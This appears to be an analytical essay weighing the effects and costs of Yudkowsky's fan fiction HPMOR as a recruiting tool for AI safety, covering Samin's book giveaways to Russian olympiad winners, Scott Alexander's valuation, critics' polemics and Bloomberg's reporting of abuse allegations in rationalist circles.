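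He still had about 6,000 sets and was running out of uses for them. He had sent 2,126 to public libraries that asked. Commenters on the LessWrong version of the post suggested puzzle contests, medical schools and hotel bedside tables. A volunteer had already set a puzzle for finalists who did not win a prize in the national cybersecurity olympiad, and sent books to those who solved it. One commenter thought that selecting gifted students to help the movement "screams 'cult tactic'". Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what is probably humanity's most important problem and decide for themselves whether to work on it.

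### The medallists disagree

On the EA Forum, two IMO medallists disagreed about the project. One did not think that olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience, saw no value in giving the story to potential alignment researchers, and was glad that no grant money had gone into the project. The other had got into AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier, and called Samin's plan "extremely reasonable".

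As evidence, Samin said that "approximately everyone" of Russian origin working on AI safety had got into it because of HPMOR. An IOI gold medallist had contacted him days before, while working through ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers.

If he is even roughly right about the Russians, the book has had an unusually strong effect there. But most of the people he had in mind must have read it before December 2022, when the parcels to winners began. The second medallist also read it without a parcel, around 2015. These cases are decent evidence that the story can move such people towards AI safety, but much weaker evidence that posting it to them does, since the text is free online. Samin guessed that a fairly high share of students at Russia's specialist schools already knew of the book. For a student who has already read it, a hardback set is mainly a nice present, though the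 organisers do get the student's email address.

One commenter on LessWrong suggested that bright children from remote places might gain more. The commenter said they were more likely to enter the Tournament of Towns, a mathematics contest with a wide reach, than to get to the national olympiad. The commenter based this on how things had worked some 35 years earlier, and Samin thought regional winners now had their travel paid. By then his team was already giving books to students at the tournament's summer conference.

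### Ratings and careers

In May 2026 Samin published some feedback in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?* Over half of the people who rated the books gave them 10 out of 10. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to turn the project's statistics into a web page, and warned that it might have got some details wrong.

The post gives no response rate and no list of questions. The project sends recipients a feedback form some time after the books arrive, and people who loved a 2,000-page novel are much more likely to fill it in than people who gave up early. If a tenth of 1,700 recipients replied, "over half" could mean fewer than a hundred people. All the recipients had also asked for the book. Still, the ratings make it unlikely that olympiad winners in general find the story childish or embarrassing, which was a reasonable worry about Harry Potter fan fiction.

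Samin's team also offered a book directly about AI to students who had already received HPMOR. They bought 1,500 copies of the Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and emailed 1,700 of these olympiad winners. Within a few days they had shipped 173 printed copies and sent out 43 electronic ones, which amounts to about one in eight of the people emailed. That is a good response to a message that may have arrived years after the first parcel. It is also the best sign so far that some recipients are still interested in Yudkowsky's ideas, though requesting a free book takes much less commitment than changing career.

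None of these figures measures careers. Samin has said that the long-term effect is "somewhat tricky to measure", and that the feedback form is not central to the project. He could learn a lot by asking the 1,700 what they now study or work on. To find out what effect the book had, he would need a comparison group, such as applicants randomly chosen to wait a few years for their copies.

Even a comparison of 750 students given the book with 750 who weren't might miss a large effect. If the book doubled the share of winners who enter AI safety from 1% to 2%, the expected result would be about fifteen entrants against eight, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Samin puts the cost of delivering an already printed set at around $5, so if a researcher is worth $1 million, one extra researcher per 200,000 sets would cover delivery. A survey of a few thousand students could not detect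 an effect that small.

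## What do supporters and critics say it produced and cost?

The most enthusiastic verdict on HPMOR as a recruiting tool comes from Scott Alexander, the blogger who ran the early LessWrong censuses. In *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a review of Yudkowsky's new book on AI, he recalled that he and many others had "gingerly suggested" that writing fan fiction was a poor use of Yudkowsky's time, since almost nobody else was working full-time on humanity's most pressing problem. He now thinks Yudkowsky proved them "wronger than anyone has ever been wrong before". He wrote that hundreds of thousands of people read the story and that it won over a substantial share of the world's ablest science and engineering undergraduates. At the rates AI companies pay, he wrote, it probably bought Yudkowsky "a few billion dollars in free labor".

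### Was it worth billions?

Alexander's evidence comes from conversations. He says he still meets bright young MIT students who work on AI safety, and that when he asks them why in public, they mention an adviser, but later admit in private that it was the fan fiction.

He is well placed to hear this, and as a former doubter he is a more credible witness than a fan. But he is also one of the people an HPMOR reader would be most likely to tell, while a student who came to the field through a machine learning course would have nothing to confess. He doesn't say how many students have told him this, or how many gave another reason. On the other hand, if readers hide the book from their colleagues, public accounts of how people entered the field will tend to leave it out.

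The price of "a few billion" is harder to defend. Suppose it means $3 billion, and the book brought in 30 people who would not otherwise have come, in line with the rough guess of a few dozen from the census figures. If each works for ten years, each of those 300 years of work has to be worth $10 million. Few AI researchers earn that much. At $1 million a year, the total is $300 million, and reaching $3 billion would take 300 recruits.

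A researcher's pay also reflects what the work is worth to the company, which may have little to do with the value of safety research. It is also unclear whether Yudkowsky would want all of this labour. Earlier in the review, Alexander explains that most people in AI safety look for incremental improvements. He says MIRI sees this as like wearing a hard hat to protect against an asteroid.

Funders' spending on recruiting may be a better guide to the price. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), Open Philanthropy alone had put nearly half a billion dollars into an AI safety talent pipeline. The money went to think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes, scholarships, and a fellowship paying student leaders up to $80,000 a year. If HPMOR was worth billions of dollars, its value was several times that spending.

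Those programmes also make it more likely that a recent recruit would have entered the field without the book. By 2023 there were dozens of student AI safety clubs. Someone who read the novel at 14, and would otherwise have joined a club at 19, gained a head start of at most five years. A reader in 2012 had far fewer other ways to enter the field, so the book's most valuable recruits were probably its early ones rather than the young students Alexander meets now.

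Still, even a tenth of his figure would be a very large return on a free novel. He is probably right that the doubters were wrong, even if his figure is too high.

### Yudkowsky's time

Doubters worried about the time Yudkowsky spent on the book, and his note of March 2015 gives some idea of how much. He wrote that the first 365,000 words took him nine months, while he was also working on other things. He slowed down after chapter 63, and the remaining 300,000 words or so took more than four years. His output fell from about 40,000 words a month to under 6,000.

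Yudkowsky blamed several mistakes: he had let the pleasure of reading reviews replace the pleasure of writing, promised chapters by set dates to spare readers who kept refreshing the page, and got bogged down in the foreshadowing he had to fulfil. He decided that any future fiction had to be less draining and must not come out of his "real work" budget, which is close to an admission that HPMOR had drawn on that budget.

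Word counts don't show how many hours Yudkowsky worked. At 500 words an hour, including plotting, the whole novel would have taken about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work. At 150 words an hour, it would have taken more than two years. Either would have been a lot of one researcher's time in a field that had so few.

If the story brought in even ten researchers who would not have come otherwise, though, they made up for two years of Yudkowsky's work within a few months of starting, unless his research was worth many times theirs. Some of his colleagues may have believed it was, since the 2012 plan had a small team working under his guidance. But MIRI now wants a ban on research that makes AI more capable, because it thinks achievable progress in safety research is far too weak to deal with the problem. That makes it hard to argue that two more years of Yudkowsky's mathematics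 would have solved it. He was also doing other outreach in those years, so some of the time he spent on the story would probably have gone into more blog posts instead of research.

### Gifted outsiders

Some critics worry more about the kind of person the book attracts. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), the software engineer Ian Duncan called HPMOR "a recruiting pipeline" for a subculture whose members now staff AI companies, safety institutes and foundations. His essay appeared on 16 September, eight days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huxiu published a Chinese translation, *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), two days after Duncan's essay.

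Duncan argues that Harry, a certified genius who is nearly always right and surrounded by less capable people, is a portrait of the book's typical readers at eleven. In his view, the movement then flattered such readers by telling them they were not arrogant but really were the heroes who would save the species. He thinks a community devoted to overcoming irrationality came to treat membership as proof of having overcome it.

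Duncan considers "heroic responsibility" the novel's most influential idea. Harry explains that if something terrible happens, it is ultimately your fault because you could have prevented it, and following the rules or expecting someone else to act is no excuse. His friend Hermione objects that this leaves other people hardly any room to act for themselves. Duncan says the story never gives her a satisfactory answer.

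This idea could plausibly lead a reader who finds the argument about AI convincing to change careers. It could also make a conscientious teenager miserable, or encourage an overconfident one to ignore rules that exist for good reasons. But Duncan only interprets the book and gives no evidence of how it affected readers.

The LessWrong survey he cites found that 87% of respondents were male and that nearly a fifth were autistic, by diagnosis or their own judgment. Those figures describe the site as a whole. In the early censuses, women were more likely than men to have arrived through HPMOR, so the novel made the readership slightly less male. The institute wanted gifted young mathematicians, which made sense when people in the field expected to need new mathematics. That choice is less obviously right now that they also have to persuade governments and the public.

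### Recruits who went to build AI

A technically gifted reader who comes to believe that AI will transform the world might decide to build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things a person can.) Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Gyges (2026) reproduces the posts in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, a polemic against the whole movement. Transformer's *Book Review*, on Yudkowsky's 2025 book, similarly calls his warnings about the power of AI "intoxicating" and mentions Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders.

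If Altman is right, this could outweigh everything else Yudkowsky has done. But Altman credited Yudkowsky and did not mention HPMOR. According to Gyges, Yudkowsky helped DeepMind by introducing two of its founders to the investor Peter Thiel, which did not depend on anyone reading HPMOR. Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, goes further and traces the "intellectual DNA" of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the rationalist movement. Even if that is right, the Sequences, the meetups and the donors also contributed.

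It is unclear how many HPMOR readers went to work on making AI more powerful, and the LessWrong census does not count them separately from safety researchers. If the book sent 20 people into safety research and five into building more capable systems, it would have done good overall only if each of the five did less than four times as much harm as each of the 20 did good. People in the field disagree widely about that ratio and about which group some of the recruits belong in. Alexander lists helping "responsible companies like Anthropic stay in the race" among the things most safety people want, while MIRI thinks the race should stop.

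Anyone who discounts the story's influence on safety researchers because they would have entered the field anyway has to discount its influence on AI developers for the same reason. Able programmers had plenty of other reasons to join AI companies. Some may have arrived more worried about the risks because they had read the story.

### What Sonia Joseph found

Some recruits suffered personally. Sonia Joseph first read HPMOR at 14 and later moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work in AI. She described what happened there to Bloomberg Businessweek, which published the story in March 2023. A LessWrong user posted long extracts under the title *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*.

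One rationalist man introduced Joseph to another as "perfect ratbait" ("rat" is short for rationalist). She heard stories of sexual misconduct by male leaders, which her peers dismissed as minor flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She alleges that an AI researcher she was dating committed sexual misconduct against her, and she reported him to the San Francisco police. She says people then questioned her mental health to discredit her. She moved to Canada, where she has continued to work in AI and tried to create a healthier research environment.

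The novel comes up directly in one episode, a dinner Joseph had at 22 with a startup founder of about 40 who moved in rationalist circles. According to the article, he bragged that Yudkowsky had modelled one of HPMOR's main professors on him. Joseph says he also defended sexual relationships between adult men and 12-year-old girls, followed her home and insisted on staying. He slept on her living-room floor, and she felt unsafe until he left in the morning. Bloomberg did not name him. One LessWrong commenter doubted that he had bragged about the character, since most people would not want to resemble that professor.

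Bloomberg interviewed eight women, including Joseph, and concluded that harassment and abuse were "distressingly common" among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Five women said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. The article also describes how a CFAR committee handled earlier claims against a volunteer whom two former partners accused of abuse in 2018. The committee largely cleared him and praised his "sense of heroic responsibility", the phrase from the novel. After an outcry, CFAR called its response "terribly inadequate", disbanded the committee and banned the man from its events.

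Many of the replies on LessWrong were defensive. Commenters complained that the article brought up old cases and left out that rationalist groups had already banned some of the men. One argued that there was no good evidence that abuse was more common there than elsewhere, but said the community should look into it and aim for much less. A woman who works on AI alignment said she had never experienced anything of the kind. Another woman, also an AI researcher, said she had experienced abuse in these communities. She found the "minimization and denial" in the thread horrifying and wrote that this is "how women get driven out of AI".

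One commenter pointed out that a mostly male group has more harassers per woman than an evenly split one, even if its men are no worse. If 1% of men harass women, a group of 1,000 people that is 10% women has nine harassers and 100 women. An evenly split group of the same size has five harassers and 500 women, so the first group has nine times as many harassers per woman. The commenter meant this partly as a defence, but it is also a reason to worry about any recruiting tool that mostly attracts men.

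The novel led Joseph towards the community where she met these men, and claiming a link to one of its characters seems to have brought status there. Nothing in the extracts suggests that she blames the novel for how the men behaved. Recruiters who reach people at 14 ought to care about what those people will find when they arrive. Yudkowsky could not have vetted everyone his readers would meet, but the organisations that ran the workshops and events had more control.

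### The fan fiction in the press

In the 2015 note, Yudkowsky himself wrote that his fiction had had "negative, as well as positive, consequences for public relations", and that it attracted sneering on social media and from mainstream journalists. He said this harmed the projects people associated with him. He held back an epilogue he had written years earlier, mainly because he expected it to cause new controversies.

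The early press included what Alexander calls "lavish positive reviews" in Syfy, Vice and The Atlantic. Duncan also cites Vice's 2015 feature, but as an early sign that journalists had noticed a belief system forming. A journalist could easily have both enjoyed the story and found its following strange.

By 2025 critics were using the fan fiction to make Yudkowsky look ridiculous. Watkins (2025) opened a hostile New Statesman profile, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, by remarking that a mainstream book seemed unnecessary after two decades of influencing powerful people "through blogging and fanfiction". The Spectator's review, *The end is nigh*, said that "through his rationalist Harry Potter fanfiction – yes, really" Yudkowsky had inspired two notorious people, Caroline Ellison and Ziz. Ellison ran Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency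 business. Ziz was the leader of the Zizians, a small group that Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes as vegan anarchist transhumanists whom others have linked to six violent deaths.

"Inspired" could mean that Ellison and Ziz loved the book, or that it led them to do what they did. The reviewer doesn't explain how the novel could have contributed to a financial collapse in Ellison's case. Ziz read HPMOR as a student in the early 2010s, while following LessWrong's debates on ethics and AI, and later went to rationalist workshops and meetups. Any of those debates, workshops or meetups could have influenced her more than the novel did.

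Writers who have looked more closely at the Zizians tend to emphasise factors other than HPMOR. In *The Zizians and the Rationalist death*, Read points to the habit of following a chain of reasoning even when it leads somewhere ridiculous. An article reposted by the Cult Education Institute, *The post-rationalist murder spree's so-called "cult" leader has finally been arrested. What?*, credits a Harry Potter fan fiction with popularising modern rationalism, but dwells on thought experiments such as Roko's Basilisk, in which a future AI punishes people who did not help to create it. Asterisk credits the Sequences, rather than HPMOR, with drawing the community together.

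The podcast *Behind the Bastards* called the first episode of its series on the group "How Harry Potter Fanfic Inspired a Death Cult", and the last one blamed fan fiction for the killing of a border patrol agent. But the host also stressed that rationality is not a cult, and distinguished a cult from a community where cults can easily form, according to the EA Forum summary *Rationalism and EA on the Behind the Bastards podcast*.

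HPMOR has had hundreds of thousands of readers, so some would have gone on to do terrible things whatever it contained. Similarly, a book this popular with clever teenagers was bound to have future scientists among its readers, so it can't be credited with every reader who became a researcher. But many of the researchers say the book changed their direction, which is better evidence of its influence than the fact that a killer had read it.

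The polemics of autumn 2026 went further than the newspapers. Gyges called AI safety's core "a sex cult started by a fan fiction author" and in effect dismissed everyone else in the field as a smokescreen. Duncan compared Yudkowsky to L. Ron Hubbard, the science fiction writer who founded Scientology, though he conceded that calling HPMOR scripture would be an exaggeration. These are opinions, and a movement's founder having written fan fiction is not evidence of sexual misconduct or of a cult. Duncan's more serious complaint, which does not depend on HPMOR, is that the people who assess AI companies and the people who work at them belong to the same small social circle. He wants compulsory declarations of interest and independent checks.

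Yudkowsky has found an audience despite the ridicule. His 2025 book was a New York Times bestseller, and in March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders featured him in a video of leading AI experts. Gyges quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, complaining that Yudkowsky's circle has made itself hard to take seriously. In a follow-up, roon called Yudkowsky "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century". People who stopped listening when they heard "Harry Potter fan fiction" are much harder to find.

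Even Alexander, before he wrote his review, turned down a request to fund copies of HPMOR for students in Bangalore. He thought the idea might be very cost-effective, but he refused because people had been so angry about the earlier attempt to spend charitable money on printing a fan fiction. He suggested that another donor could pay and that he might buy the credit for the project afterwards if someone produced evidence that it had done good. That way, he wrote, he could support it "without looking like a crazy person".
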